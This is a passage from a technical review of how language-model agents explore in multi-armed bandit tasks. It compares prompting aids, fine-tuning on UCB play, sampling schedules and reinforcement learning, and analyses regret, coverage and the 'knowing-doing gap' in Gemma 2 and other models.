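| Fine-tuning on UCB runs | A history only | Apply what training put into its weights |

Nie and colleagues call the version with UCB components "algorithm-guided support". Its prompt shows the average reward, labeled "exploitation value", next to UCB's bonus, labeled "exploration bonus". The next table gives the win rates on the 16 ordinary tasks. The example runs come from the easiest task and the fine-tuning data from the hardest.

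| Agent | Gemma 2B | Gemma 9B | Flash | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw history | 7.6 | 10.5 | 27.7 | 45.5 |
| Summarised history | 10.5 | 5.3 | 34.8 | 60.0 |
| UCB components | 4.9 | 4.1 | 32.2 | 59.6 |
| Raw history and example runs | 4.7 | 7.2 | 27.5 | 38.1 |
| Summarised history and example runs | 4.3 | 9.2 | 50.2 | 56.4 |
| Raw history after fine-tuning | – | – | 65.6 | – |

UCB itself scored 90.6.

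Summaries clearly helped Pro, but the Gemma models did badly with every aid. Summaries had also seemed to help GPT-4 on a single five-armed bandit, and *Semantic Bandits* (2026) reports better overall results with them for a later model, Qwen3-32B.

The UCB components are more surprising, because overall they did not improve on the summary. Pro's scores of 60.0 and 59.6 differ by only two wins out of 512. The components helped Flash with 20 arms, where it scored 37.9 compared with 21.9 for raw history, but with 5 arms it scored lower, 26.6 compared with 33.6.

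An agent that added the two numbers and picked the largest sum would play exactly like UCB, so the models can't have been doing this consistently. This may be because the printed prompts contain no instruction to add the numbers.

An experiment in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* separates these steps more clearly. Qwen2.5 7B chose repeatedly between two arms with success rates of 0.6 and 0.4. When the prompt only reminded it to consider less-tried options, its regret was 20.0, and in half the runs it mostly chose the worse arm in the last ten rounds. When the prompt contained the UCB formula and left the calculation to the model, regret fell to 13.5. When a program computed the final scores and the model only had to name the arm with the higher one, regret was 9.9, almost the same as the 9.8 of UCB alone. In that last case, all the exploration came from the formula.

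### Behavior over 1,000 rounds

Nie and colleagues also recorded how often each agent chose the best arm in the tasks with rewards of 0 or 1, shown in the table as percentages. The figures for the last 250 rounds are calculated from the running totals in the paper. The last two columns give the least-chosen arm's share of choices, rescaled so that 100 means the agent chose every arm equally often.

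| Player | Best arm, first 100 rounds | Best arm, all 1,000 rounds | Best arm, last 250 rounds | Least-chosen arm, first 100 rounds | Least-chosen arm, all 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 32.7 | 65.0 | 72 | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| Pro, summary | 15.1 | 23.5 | 25 | 79.0 | 10.5 |
| Pro, UCB components | 11.9 | 23.9 | 26 | 73.8 | 9.5 |
| Flash, summary | 9.3 | 10.7 | 11 | 10.2 | 1.1 |
| Flash, UCB components | 14.4 | 16.8 | 17 | 11.3 | 1.1 |
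| Gemma 9B, summary | 5.8 | 8.0 | 9 | 6.9 | 16.5 |

Random choice would pick the best arm 5% of the time with 20 arms and 20% of the time with 5. Flash stayed in that range throughout, so it learned almost nothing about which arm was best. But it wasn't choosing at random, because the share of pulls going to its least-chosen arm fell about tenfold as the number of rounds rose tenfold, which means that arm got almost no further pulls after round 100.

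Pro spread its first 100 choices almost as evenly as UCB, but then it stopped exploring too early. It rarely pulled its least-chosen arm after round 100 and almost never after round 250, while UCB nearly doubled its own least-chosen arm's count between rounds 100 and 1,000.

Spreading 100 rounds evenly over 20 arms gives each arm only five pulls. The average of five rewards has a standard deviation of about 0.22 when the success rate is 0.6 or 0.4, so it can't reliably reveal a gap of 0.2. Pro's failure therefore looks like that of a greedy rule with a longer opening phase, and printing UCB's bonuses didn't correct it.

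### A curve fitted to regret

To describe how regret grows, Nie and colleagues fitted this curve to each agent's results:

$$f(T) = \frac{\lambda_1 (\log T)^{\alpha}}{\Delta} + \beta T + \lambda_2,$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the two best arms. The parameter $\beta$ is the regret an agent keeps adding every round, however long it plays, and should be 0 for a good algorithm. The parameter $\alpha$ controls the part that grows more slowly, with $\alpha = 1$ for the logarithmic growth that UCB guarantees.

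In the fit, Pro had nearly sublinear regret when given summaries or UCB components. Fine-tuned Flash also had sublinear regret, with a lower $\alpha$. The Gemma models had a positive $\beta$ with almost every aid. On the harder tasks, far fewer agents had a $\beta$ of 0.

Regret can still grow quickly when $\beta$ is 0. With $\alpha = 7$, the logarithmic term roughly doubles between rounds 500 and 1,000, as a linear term would. The fit also tends to push either $\alpha$ or $\beta$ towards 0, whichever describes the curve less well, so the two need to be interpreted together.

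Pro looks worse when judged by its arm choices. With rewards of 0 or 1, all the worse arms have the same success rate, so every wrong choice adds the full gap to regret. Pro's regret per round fell from about 85% of the gap in the first 100 rounds to about 75% in the last 250, while UCB's fell from 67% to 28%. Over the range tested, Pro's regret in these tasks was still growing almost linearly.

### Learning from UCB's play

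Example runs helped Gemini Flash but hurt Gemini Pro. With summaries, they raised Flash's win rate from 34.8 to 50.2 and lowered Pro's from 60.0 to 56.4. Nie and colleagues suggest that hand-made examples may disrupt a larger model's chain of thought. Pro's score also fell with raw-history prompts, but the explanation is doubtful at least there, because the raw-history prompts printed in the paper forbid written reasoning.

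Fine-tuning changes the model's weights instead of its prompt. Nie and colleagues had UCB play 50 games of a task and trained Flash to predict UCB's next choice from the history up to that point. The training minimises

$$L(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log \pi(a_t^{\text{UCB}} \mid H_t^{\text{UCB}})\bigr],$$

where $H_t^{\text{UCB}}$ is the history in UCB's own game and $\pi$ gives the model's probability for each choice.

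With raw history, the fine-tuned Flash scored 65.6, higher than the larger Pro scored with any aid. This is the study's best evidence that a model can explore by itself, because no program computes averages or bonuses during play, although the strategy still comes from UCB.

The training task used the same clothes scenario as some of the test tasks, though with different arm names and success rates. In a stricter test, Flash trained on games from the easiest task, with 5 videos and a large gap, and then played the hard tasks with 20 arms. It scored 48.4, compared with 34.0 for the original Flash with summaries and 43.0 with example runs added. So it seems to have learned something more general than the training task.

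Flash still scored well below UCB's 90.6. One likely reason is that it trained only on histories that UCB produced. When Flash plays by itself, an early mistake leads to histories that UCB would rarely produce, and training gave it little guidance for those.

Fine-tuning worked much worse when the records already contained computed statistics. Flash then scored only 28.3, lower than without fine-tuning. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the richer information in raw histories, but the statistics contain everything UCB uses to choose, so missing information can't be the reason. They also found the opposite result in the film tasks.

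### Recommending films to different users

The two remaining tasks are contextual bandits, in which the agent sees information about the situation before each choice. In each round, the agent recommends one of 10 or 30 popular films to a new user. The prompt gives the user's age, gender, occupation and location, along with five numbers that describe the user's taste. The researchers derived these numbers from real ratings in the MovieLens dataset. Each film also has five hidden numbers, and the reward is the sum of the user's numbers weighted by the film's.

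In the larger task, the agent would have to learn 150 hidden numbers in 200 rounds. Krishnamurthy and colleagues expected simple summaries to be insufficient for this kind of problem.

The standard algorithm for such tasks is LinUCB. For each film, it estimates the weights $\hat\theta$ by a regression on the users who have already received that film. It then scores the film for a user with features $x$ as

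$$x^{\top}\hat\theta + \alpha\sqrt{x^{\top}(D^{\top}D + I)^{-1}x},$$

where each row of $D$ holds the features of one of those earlier users. The first term is the predicted rating. The second is the bonus, which is large if few similar users have received the film. The researchers built the task so that ratings really are linear in the user's features, which suits LinUCB perfectly.

In the algorithm-guided version, a program runs the regressions and prints both terms for each film. The table shows how often Flash won, depending on whether these hints were available during learning and during play.

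| Flash | No hints during play | Hints during play |
|---|---|---|
| No examples or fine-tuning | 0.0 | 46.4 |
| Example runs without hints | 3.6 | 42.9 |
| Example runs with hints | 10.7 | 60.7 |
| Fine-tuned without hints | 28.6 | 64.3 |
| Fine-tuned with hints | 28.6 | 89.3 |

With 15 players and two tasks, each player's score is based on only 28 comparisons. LinUCB won 27, for a score of 96.4, and the best version of Flash won 25. Pro scored 7.1 with raw history and 64.3 with hints, but only 25.0 when it also received example runs.

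Flash's performance depended mostly on the hints LinUCB computed. After training with the hints, Flash won 89.3% of comparisons when it also had them during play, but without them it scored only 28.6, the same as if it had never seen them. Fine-tuning had taught it to use LinUCB's numbers, but it still couldn't produce a good substitute for them.

Other scaffolds take the final choice away from the model as well. In *OLIVIA* (2026), a LinUCB layer scores the actions open to a language-model agent and selects one. *When Do We Need LLMs?* (2026) describes a scaffold where the model predicts each arm's reward several times. A program adds the standard deviation of the predictions to their mean and picks the arm with the highest total. The disagreement among the predictions serves as the measure of uncertainty, which the program's rule turns into exploration.

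### Carrying out an algorithm in words

In *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, Arumugam and Griffiths (2025) split a known algorithm, posterior sampling for reinforcement learning, into steps and gave each step to a language model. The algorithm extends Thompson sampling to problems where actions also change the situation.

One model keeps a written description of what the agent knows and how uncertain it is. Another reads this description and writes one plausible version of the world. A third chooses the actions that would be best if that version were true. After each episode, which in a bandit is a single pull, the first model updates the description. None of the prompts includes an instruction to explore.

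On the hard five-armed bandit, with GPT-4o in all three roles, the first model started from a uniform belief about each arm and kept correct counts of successes and failures without further instruction. But at temperatures up to 1, the model that was supposed to draw plausible success rates at random often gave the highest rate to the arm with the most successes so far. The agent therefore behaved greedily in many runs, and Arumugam and Griffiths expect its regret would become linear in longer games. At a temperature of 1.2, its choices looked more like Thompson sampling, and its regret over 100 rounds was lower than that of the real algorithm, though this comparison used only 20 runs.

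In this design, the scaffold requires the agent to act on a random draw from its beliefs, and the model makes the draw. The model did this badly until the researchers found a suitable temperature. For a bandit, ordinary code can draw exactly from a Beta distribution with very little computation, so using the model for this step adds nothing.

Posterior sampling with a language model is more useful when the beliefs are hard to write as a formula. In Wordle and a three-digit lock puzzle, the agent using it had lower regret than three other designs for language-model agents. In Wordle, even with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the best of the other designs was not significantly better than posterior sampling with GPT-4o.

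The agent did worse when outcomes were random and it had to plan ahead. In RiverSwim, a small test, it can collect a tiny reward at one end of a river or swim against the current to reach a large one at the other. With three positions, GPT-4o had nearly linear regret, partly because it misread probabilities and planned badly, while OpenAI's o1-mini matched the standard algorithm. With four positions, o1-mini's regret became linear too.

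Another experiment shows how much the choice of algorithm matters. One of ten arms gives a reward of 1 and the rest give nothing. An eleventh arm gives $1/(2k)$ if arm $k$ is the good one, so a single pull identifies the good arm with a regret of less than 1. Thompson sampling never pulls the eleventh arm, because that arm can't be the best under any belief. It tries the others one by one, with an average regret of 4.5 before it finds the good one. The language-model version had the same weakness. Arumugam and Griffiths then prompted the models to estimate each action's expected regret and how much information it would provide, and used a program to find the best trade-off between the two. This agent pulled the informative arm first in its ten runs.

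### Changing how actions are sampled

Gurjar and colleagues propose DORA Explorer, which changes how the model picks an action but not the model's beliefs. Raising the temperature may only reword the same action or produce an invalid one. DORA instead prompts the model for a list of possible actions and scores each by the average log-probability the model gives to its words, with a small penalty if the probabilities vary a lot between words. A program then draws an action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda s_a}$, where $s_a$ is its score.

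A low $\lambda$ makes the choice nearly uniform, and a high one favours the top score. In the bandit experiments, $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 40 on a fixed schedule. In a 500-round game, an arm with a score 0.5 higher than another's is about 1.3 times as likely to be drawn in round 100, 4.6 times as likely in round 250, and over 1,000 times as likely in round 400.

The table compares regret on three bandits. The model is Llama-3.1 8B with a summarised history.

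| Bandit | UCB | Thompson sampling | Greedy rule | DORA | Same model, temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 arms, 200 rounds | 13.7 | 17.6 | 20.3 | 15.3 | 36.0 |
| 5 arms, 500 rounds | 17.6 | 25.7 | 48.5 | 28.7 | 90.0 |
| 9 arms, 500 rounds | 30.8 | 43.3 | 46.7 | 45.9 | 131.3 |

DORA had no suffix failures with five arms and reduced the model's regret by more than half on all three bandits, but with nine arms it was hardly better than the greedy rule. The researchers tuned its settings on the five-armed bandit, so the five-armed results somewhat overstate how well it works.

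The schedule sets how much the agent explores, and the model only influences which arms the agent favours. The schedule does not depend on the rewards, but it does depend on the length of the game, which must be known in advance. Because it scales with that length, the agent spends the same share of rounds exploring however long it plays. Its regret should therefore grow linearly in the long run, unlike that of UCB or Thompson sampling.

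Gurjar and colleagues found the fixed schedule unsuitable for text adventure games, where an agent may need to explore at any point, such as when it gets stuck in a loop. In another version, the model chooses at each step whether to explore and which $\lambda$ to use. On a set of cooking games, Qwen2.5 7B scored 43.0% of the available points this way, compared with 5.8% under the fixed schedule.

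In this version, the model contributes much more to the exploration. Qwen scored 15.3% on the cooking games when a program chose at random from the model's list of actions, compared with 45.4% with the full method and 29.2% with plain prompting. Besides a varied list, the method needed the model's own probabilities to pick out the actions worth trying.

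## Why Gemma 2 models stop exploring

The small Gemma 2 models did badly in BanditBench whatever help they received. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Thomas Schmied and colleagues investigated why and separated three causes of high regret: settling on a good arm too early, copying the arm that appears most often in the prompt, and working out the right arm but choosing another. They then tried to correct these failures with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make rewarded outputs more likely.

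The experiments used Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, mostly on BanditBench games with coloured buttons. Each game had 5, 10 or 20 arms and lasted 50 rounds. Each arm's average reward was a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Individual rewards varied around that average with a standard deviation of 0.1, 1 or 3. The prompt gave the raw history and asked the model to reason briefly and then pick a colour. The tests ran at temperature 0.

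### Arms the models never try

Schmied and colleagues measured greediness by coverage, the share of arms that the model has tried at least once. With $K$ arms, of which arm $a$ has had $n_a(t)$ pulls by round $t$, coverage is

$$C_t = \frac{\#\{a : n_a(t) > 0\}}{K}.$$

With 10 arms, the 2B model tried 40% of them on average over 64 games, and the 9B and 27B models tried 65%. Without written reasoning, all three tried only about 25%. Coverage stopped rising after about 10 rounds and stayed flat when the researchers extended the game to 100 rounds for the 2B and 27B models. A player choosing at random would try more than 99% of the arms in 50 rounds.

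The greedy rule described earlier pulls every arm once before settling on one, so its coverage is 100%. The Gemma models were greedier, because they settled on the best of the few arms they had tried.

The labels also affected how much the models explored. When numbers replaced the colours, the 27B model's coverage rose to almost 90% with 10 arms. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, including a 70B Llama model, showed the same early flattening. With 20 arms, the highest coverage was 65% for Llama 3, 45% for Gemma 2 and 35% for Qwen 2.5.

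Low coverage isn't always a mistake, because every first try uses up a round. Suppose a player tries $m$ of $K$ arms once each and then repeats the one that paid best. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, half of the winner's first reward is luck on average. The player's expected regret is then

$$T e_K - (T-m)\,\frac{e_m}{\sqrt{2}},$$

where $e_n$ is the expected largest value among $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. The table gives the results for coverage levels close to those in the study.

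| Arms available | Arms tried | Regret after 50 rounds | Regret after 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 43 | 408 |
| 10 | 7 | 36 | 298 |
| 10 | 10 | 33 | 236 |
| 20 | 9 | 50 | 418 |
| 20 | 20 | 54 | 300 |

With 20 arms and 50 rounds, this player does better by trying nine arms than by trying them all. This fits the otherwise puzzling result that the untrained 9B and 27B models had lower regret than UCB in the 20-arm games, which Schmied and colleagues attribute to the short horizon. Over 500 rounds, the player who tried every arm is far ahead, so the disadvantage of committing early mostly appears after the 50 rounds that the study measured.

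### Copying the most frequent action

In an ordinary game, the best arm so far is usually also the one pulled most often, so it is hard to tell whether a model repeats an arm because it paid well or because its name appears often in the prompt. Schmied and colleagues separated these explanations with artificial histories. They generated 2 to 10 rounds of random play, repeated the last action up to 100 times, and computed the model's probability for each of the 10 buttons.

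A choice counted as greedy if it was the arm with the best observed rewards in the history, as frequent if it was the most common arm, and as other if it was neither. An arm that was both best and most common counted as greedy, so a frequent choice always means that the model passed over an arm with better observed rewards.

The 2B model chose the repeated arm in 96% of cases and became more certain of it as the repetitions increased. The 27B model chose the repeated arm in only 14% of cases, mostly choosing the greedy arm instead, and became less certain with more repetitions.

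This copying is probably not specific to bandits. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) describes the same tendency in ordinary text. After a sentence appeared ten times in the prompt, every model tested was much more likely to produce it again. Even the probability of a string of random tokens could rise from near zero to near one. One of the models had 30 billion parameters, so size alone may not remove the tendency, although reproducing a sentence is a different task from choosing between rewards.

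In a real game, copying and greediness can reinforce each other. A model that presses green a few times because green gave good rewards early also fills its prompt with the word "green". This repetition makes the 2B model more likely to press green again, even if later rewards are poor.

### Computing UCB values and playing another arm

The 27B model could be greedy simply because it doesn't know a better strategy. To test this, Schmied and colleagues prompted it to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate every button's UCB value and choose accordingly. It played 64 games of 50 rounds and could write up to 2,048 tokens per round, compared with 256 in the other experiments. The smaller models had trouble calculating the values and putting them in the required format, so the researchers tested only the 27B model.

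A program recalculated the true UCB values from the history. The model's reasoning counted as correct if it gave the highest value to the arm with the highest true UCB value, even if its numbers were inexact. Its action counted as optimal if it chose that arm, and as greedy if it instead chose the best of the arms already tried. The table gives the results as percentages of all rounds.

| Reasoning | Greedy action | Optimal action | Other action |
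|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 58.1 | 21.6 | 10.6 |
| Incorrect | 7.2 | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The researchers report that 87% of the model's reasoning was correct, although the top row adds up to 90%. When its reasoning was correct, the model chose the optimal arm about 24% of the time and the greedy arm about 64%. They call this failure to act on correct reasoning the knowing-doing gap.

The scoring makes the gap look broader than it is. An untried arm has an infinite UCB value because its bonus divides by zero pulls. While any arm is untried, the model can therefore reason correctly without arithmetic by giving the untried arms a value of infinity. Once the model has tried every arm, the greedy and optimal actions are the same by definition, and the program counts them as optimal. The program can therefore count an action as greedy only while some arm is untried, so some arm was untried in at least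 65% of rounds.

Failing to try every arm early on also counts against the model on many later steps. With 10 arms, a run that tries six and then repeats the best of them has 12% optimal and 88% greedy actions, while a run that tries all ten and then follows UCB has 100% optimal actions. The gap therefore mostly measures how long the model left arms untried, and is a weaker measure of whether it can follow UCB once it has tried them all. Leaving arms untried is still a striking failure, because the prompt told the model to use an algorithm that tries every arm first.

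### Was it just a slip?

In 85% of the cases where the model reasoned correctly but didn't take the optimal action, it chose the best arm it had already tried. This suggests that the errors weren't random slips from losing track during a long answer, because random slips would have been spread more evenly over the arms.

Unclear instructions are also an unlikely cause. In preliminary experiments, the results were similar when the researchers explicitly told the model to prefer untried buttons and explained that an infinite value is strictly better than any other.

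The one full answer printed in the study suggests a narrower problem, that the model did not choose a button to which it had given the highest value. After 11 rounds, it had pressed only blue and green. It gave blue a value of 1.17, green 1.47 and the other buttons infinity, noting that it would explore those later. It then wrote that green had the highest value and chose green. The infinite values were correct, but the formula gives 1.58 for blue and 1.62 for green.

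In this answer, the action matches the conclusion of the written reasoning, but that conclusion contradicts the list of values it is drawn from. The model may have compared only the finite numbers, or it may have treated exploration as something it could postpone. In both cases, the model lists the right value but doesn't use it, so "knowing" overstates what its reasoning shows. Replacing infinity with a large finite number in the prompt's formula could help tell these explanations apart.

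Another possibility is that the model settles on an action before it finishes reasoning. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* with gpt-oss-20b, which had to find a key and reach a goal on a small grid. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose a move. Its preferred move usually stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. When the model wrote that it had made a decision, its preference had nearly always settled already, typically 523 tokens earlier. If Gemma 2 works the same way, some of its UCB calculations may come too late to affect the choice.

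Even then, written reasoning could still matter. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) had two Qwen models of 8 and 9 billion parameters move files while avoiding locked ones. When given reasoning written for a slightly different history, the models followed it even where it contradicted their own history. An accurate table of the locks helped less than the models' own reasoning. Similarly, when Nie and colleagues printed UCB's bonuses in the prompt, the models still didn't follow UCB. In both cases, correct information wasn't enough without reasoning that led from it to a choice.

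For smaller models, the calculation itself can be the main obstacle. *PaperGuide* (2026) ran a similar test on Qwen2.5-7B with three arms. The model identified the right arm in only 13.7% of rounds and chose it in 41.6% of those. Random guessing would be right a third of the time, so many of the failures were probably missing or unusable answers. A player can try all three arms in three rounds, and after that the test requires real arithmetic.

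### Reinforcement learning on the model's own reasoning

Schmied and colleagues then trained the 2B and 9B models on bandit games. In each batch, a model played 16 games drawn from a pool of 512, writing its reasoning and choice in every round. An answer without a valid choice received a penalty of 5. The training credited each answer with all the rewards from that round to the end of the game, so trying a new arm can get credit for leading to better choices later, even if it earns no immediate reward.

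If $z$ is the model's answer to prompt $c$, the training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\min\bigl(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A\bigr)\bigr] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(z \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(z \mid c)}.$$

Here $A$ is how much the later rewards exceeded expectations, and $\rho$ is the ratio of the answer's new probability to its probability when the model wrote it. Training makes answers with positive $A$ more likely and those with negative $A$ less likely. The clipping removes the incentive to change an answer's probability by more than about 20% in one step. The last term penalizes the model for moving far from its original behavior.

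After 30,000 updates, the 2B model's regret on new bandits was clearly lower. Its coverage with 10 arms fell at first but ended 12 percentage points higher. In the frequency test, its share of frequent choices fell from 96% to 67%. With at most ten repetitions, this share halved from 70% to 35%, but it remained high with many repetitions.

The evidence for the 9B model is mixed. The researchers report lower regret after training, but note in the appendix that the untrained version did better in the main comparison. They suggest that the trained model explored more and that 50 rounds were too few for the extra exploration to improve its results. They conclude that training narrows the knowing-doing gap, but they measured that gap only in the 27B model, and the training results are for the two smaller models.

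The improvement depended on written reasoning. When the 2B model was trained without it, its regret barely matched that of the untrained model with reasoning. Doubling the token limit from 256 to 512 brought the 2B model to about the level of the trained 9B model.

With ordinary rewards, the 2B model did not learn to try every arm, so Schmied and colleagues added a bonus of 1 during training whenever it chose an untried arm. This raised coverage from about 50% with ordinary training to 70% and brought regret closer to UCB's. The bonus is the same for every new arm and doesn't depend on how many rounds remain, so it rewards novelty whether or not the information is worth having. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports that regret also fell in other bandit training, partly because the models learned more exploitative strategies.

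Imitation worked better than reinforcement learning. After training on 32,000 games played by UCB, the 2B model had regret comparable to UCB's, whether or not the training examples included written calculations. A 2B model is therefore large enough to play these games well.

### Forcing one try of every arm

The largest improvement without imitation came from a scaffold that made the model try each arm once before choosing freely. This lowered regret at every model size. The first version of *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (April 2025) reports that the 27B model almost matched UCB with this scaffold. It concludes that the models choose well once they have information about every arm, and that their main weakness is collecting it.

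In these games, the 27B model could use rewards from ten arms but didn't gather them, even when it gave the untried arms the highest value in its reasoning. The 2B model also copies frequent actions, so information alone helps it less reliably.

But low regret after a forced start doesn't show that a model can explore. The scaffold makes the first ten exploratory choices, and such a short game may need little more exploration. In the calculation above, a player who tries all ten arms and never explores again has a regret of 33 after 50 rounds, compared with 77 for random choice. The arms' average rewards also differ a lot, so one reward from each is quite informative.

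On the hard bandit from the GPT-4 study, a single reward of 0 or 1 gives much less information about an arm, and the greedy rule often fails even though it tries every arm. A forced start doesn't make a model return to arms that did badly at first. Schmied and colleagues measured coverage over 100 rounds but not whether models recheck arms they have already tried, so their results don't show how the 27B model would do on this bandit.

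### Larger and later models

The knowing-doing test covered only one model from 2024, so it is a poor guide to current systems. Models trained to reason at length have shown a much smaller gap on at least one task. In *From Knowing to Acting* (2026), models had to recognise that a problem required an external tool and then use it. The standard version of Qwen3-235B combined correct judgment with the wrong action more often than wrong judgment with the right action, by 42.6 percentage points, but the difference was only 2.0 points for the reasoning version.

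On longer tasks, however, recent models can still respond badly to a problem they have diagnosed correctly. In *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 managed a simulated importer's stock for 26 weeks and had to infer hidden problems, such as a congested port, from noisy weekly reports. Each model identified 84% to 88% of these problems, usually in the week they began. Yet DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 scored worse on average than a fixed ordering rule that ignored the warning signs.

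Some of these failures differed in form from Gemma 2's. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes stopped ordering during a blockage and ran out of stock, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro once spent more on protection against a two-week canal closure than the protection saved. The frequency of stock-outs is a poor measure of the gap. Stock-outs were more common in weeks when the models had identified the problem, probably because severe problems are easier to notice and harder to fix.

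## Training language models to lower their regret

Fine-tuning on games played by UCB improved a Gemini model in BanditBench, and reinforcement learning lowered the regret of the smallest Gemma 2 model. But lower regret in a short game doesn't show that a model has learned to explore. In *When Greedy Wins*, Sanxing Chen and colleagues compared several kinds of training on the same bandits and examined the strategies the models learned. Training lowered average regret to about the level of UCB and Thompson sampling, but it also made a 7-billion-parameter model more likely to abandon the best arm early and never return to it.

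### Imitation and three kinds of reward

Chen and colleagues trained the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen 2.5 on games with five arms and 50 rounds. In one set of games, each arm's average reward was drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and individual rewards varied around that average with the same standard deviation. In the other set, rewards were 0 or 1, and each arm's success rate was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They trained each model on only one set. In the prompt, they summarised the game's history and asked the model to write out its reasoning before choosing an arm.

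For imitation, the researchers fine-tuned the models on about 32,000 situations from games played by UCB, each with a written calculation of every arm's UCB value and the resulting choice. For reinforcement learning, the models played new games and wrote their own reasoning, and the researchers tried three kinds of reward.

The raw reward, which is whatever the chosen arm returns, is noisy. If the best arm averages 1 and another averages 0.4, one pull of the worse arm gives a higher reward than one pull of the best arm about a third of the time, so training often reinforces the wrong choice.

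The regret-shaped reward removes this noise by using the arms' true averages, which the experimenters know:

$$\tilde r_t = 1 - \frac{\mu^* - \mu(a_t)}{\mu^* - \min_a \mu(a)}.$$

The best arm always earns 1 and the worst always earns 0. If the three arms average 1, 0.4 and −1, the middle arm earns 0.7 every time. Chen and colleagues argue that this change doesn't affect which policy is best. That is true of using averages, but dividing by the range between the best and worst averages changes how much each bandit counts. A loss of 0.1 where the averages span 0.5 now lowers the reward as much as a loss of 0.6 where they span 3.

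The agreement reward is 1 if the model picks the arm that UCB would pick given the same history, and 0 otherwise. Because each choice gets its own reward, training doesn't require working out which earlier choice led to a later reward. The teacher was a fairly greedy version of UCB, with a bonus about a third as large as UCB1's.

### Results over 300 rounds

The researchers tested the models on 64 bandits for 300 rounds, six times the training length. The table covers the models trained and tested on normally distributed rewards. The last column gives the percentage of runs with a suffix failure from round 150 on.

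| Player | Average reward | Best arm (%) | Greedy choices (%) | Suffix failures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 1.04 | 80.6 | 95.4 | 4.7 |
| Thompson sampling | 1.00 | 78.5 | 85.2 | 0.0 |
| Greedy rule | 1.01 | 71.7 | 98.3 | 25.0 |
| 7B, untrained | 0.79 | 63.1 | 65.4 | 0.0 |
| 7B, imitation | 1.05 | 81.3 | 95.5 | 6.2 |
| 7B, raw reward | 1.01 | 79.8 | 91.7 | 4.7 |
| 7B, regret-shaped reward | 1.01 | 81.1 | 95.8 | 6.2 |
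| 7B, agreement reward | 1.05 | 85.7 | 97.0 | 9.4 |
| 3B, untrained | 0.43 | 32.7 | 67.8 | 12.5 |
| 3B, imitation | 1.04 | 80.8 | 93.9 | 9.4 |
| 3B, raw reward | 0.69 | 49.1 | 76.0 | 7.8 |
| 3B, regret-shaped reward | 0.75 | 56.9 | 71.5 | 1.6 |
| 3B, agreement reward | 0.95 | 71.2 | 89.0 | 17.2 |

All players faced the same bandits, so differences in average reward correspond to differences in regret, apart from noise. The 7B model's average reward rose from 0.79 to 1.05, which lowers its regret by about 78 over 300 rounds. With every kind of training, this model matched or beat Thompson sampling.

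Chen and colleagues also report that the models trained on UCB's choices had regret as low as UCB's or lower. The table is better evidence that they matched UCB than that they beat it, because noise gives each player's average reward a standard error of about 0.007, so a lead of 0.01 could be chance. The agreement-trained model chose the best arm more often, which is stronger evidence of an advantage.

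The 3B model learned much less from raw or regret-shaped rewards. It did well only when UCB supplied the training signal, probably because it is hard to learn from rewards alone which early choices improve later results.

### Transfer to other bandits

The 7B models also did well on many bandits outside their training set. With ten arms, the untrained model soon stopped improving, while the trained models remained stable. Models trained on one family of rewards generally did reasonably well on the other, though the worst runs varied more for models trained with raw or regret-shaped rewards.

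Models trained by imitation made systematic errors when rewards were negative. They had trained only on rewards of 0 and 1, so their examples included no UCB calculations with negative numbers. After calculating the arms' values, they often chose an arm other than the one with the highest value. The 7B model did this 78% of the time in one test. Lowering all the arms' averages by 1 increased this to 89%, and raising them by 1 reduced it to 44%. The model trained with the agreement reward did much better, although it too had trained only on rewards of 0 and 1.

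The models performed well with more noise when the arms' average rewards also spread further apart, as in BanditBench. They did poorly when noise increased but the averages stayed between 0 and 1. The researchers attribute the poor performance to greedy behavior that worked in the easier training games. The model trained on raw rewards did slightly better on these harder bandits.

### Lower regret with more lost runs

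Before training, the 7B model explored too much. It chose the arm with the best average only 65% of the time, but it had no suffix failures in 64 runs. After training, it had between three and six, depending on the method. The distribution of best-arm choices across runs also went from one peak to two, with the trained model choosing the best arm almost always in some runs and very rarely in others.

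The agreement reward led to six failures compared with none, a difference that would be unusual by chance (p of about 0.03). The other methods each led to three or four failures, which is weaker evidence on its own. All the trained 7B models failed far less often than the greedy rule, which lost the best arm in 16 runs.

Training didn't always increase failures in the 3B model. The untrained model had eight failures, and training with the regret-shaped reward reduced them to one, although the model still chose the best arm only 57% of the time. Training with the agreement reward increased failures to eleven, even though average reward more than doubled.

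An agent with a suffix failure loses little reward if it settles on an arm that is almost as good as the best one. When the average rewards of five arms are drawn from a standard normal distribution, the two best arms differ by less than 0.1 in about one bandit in nine. The number of failures therefore needs to be read together with the size of the losses. This is difficult with the study's plots, which focus on typical runs and sometimes leave out outliers.

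Average regret can fall while failures become more common. Suppose, for example, that each wrong choice adds 0.5 to the regret. A careful player explores a lot at first and has a regret of $4 \ln T$ after $T$ rounds in every run. In nine runs out of ten, a hasty player makes eight wrong choices and then settles on the best arm. In the tenth run, it chooses a wrong arm from the start and never switches.

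| Rounds | Careful player | Hasty player, nine runs in ten | Hasty player, tenth run | Hasty player, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15.6 | 4 | 25 | 6.1 |
| 300 | 22.8 | 4 | 150 | 18.6 |
| 3,000 | 32.0 | 4 | 1,500 | 153.6 |

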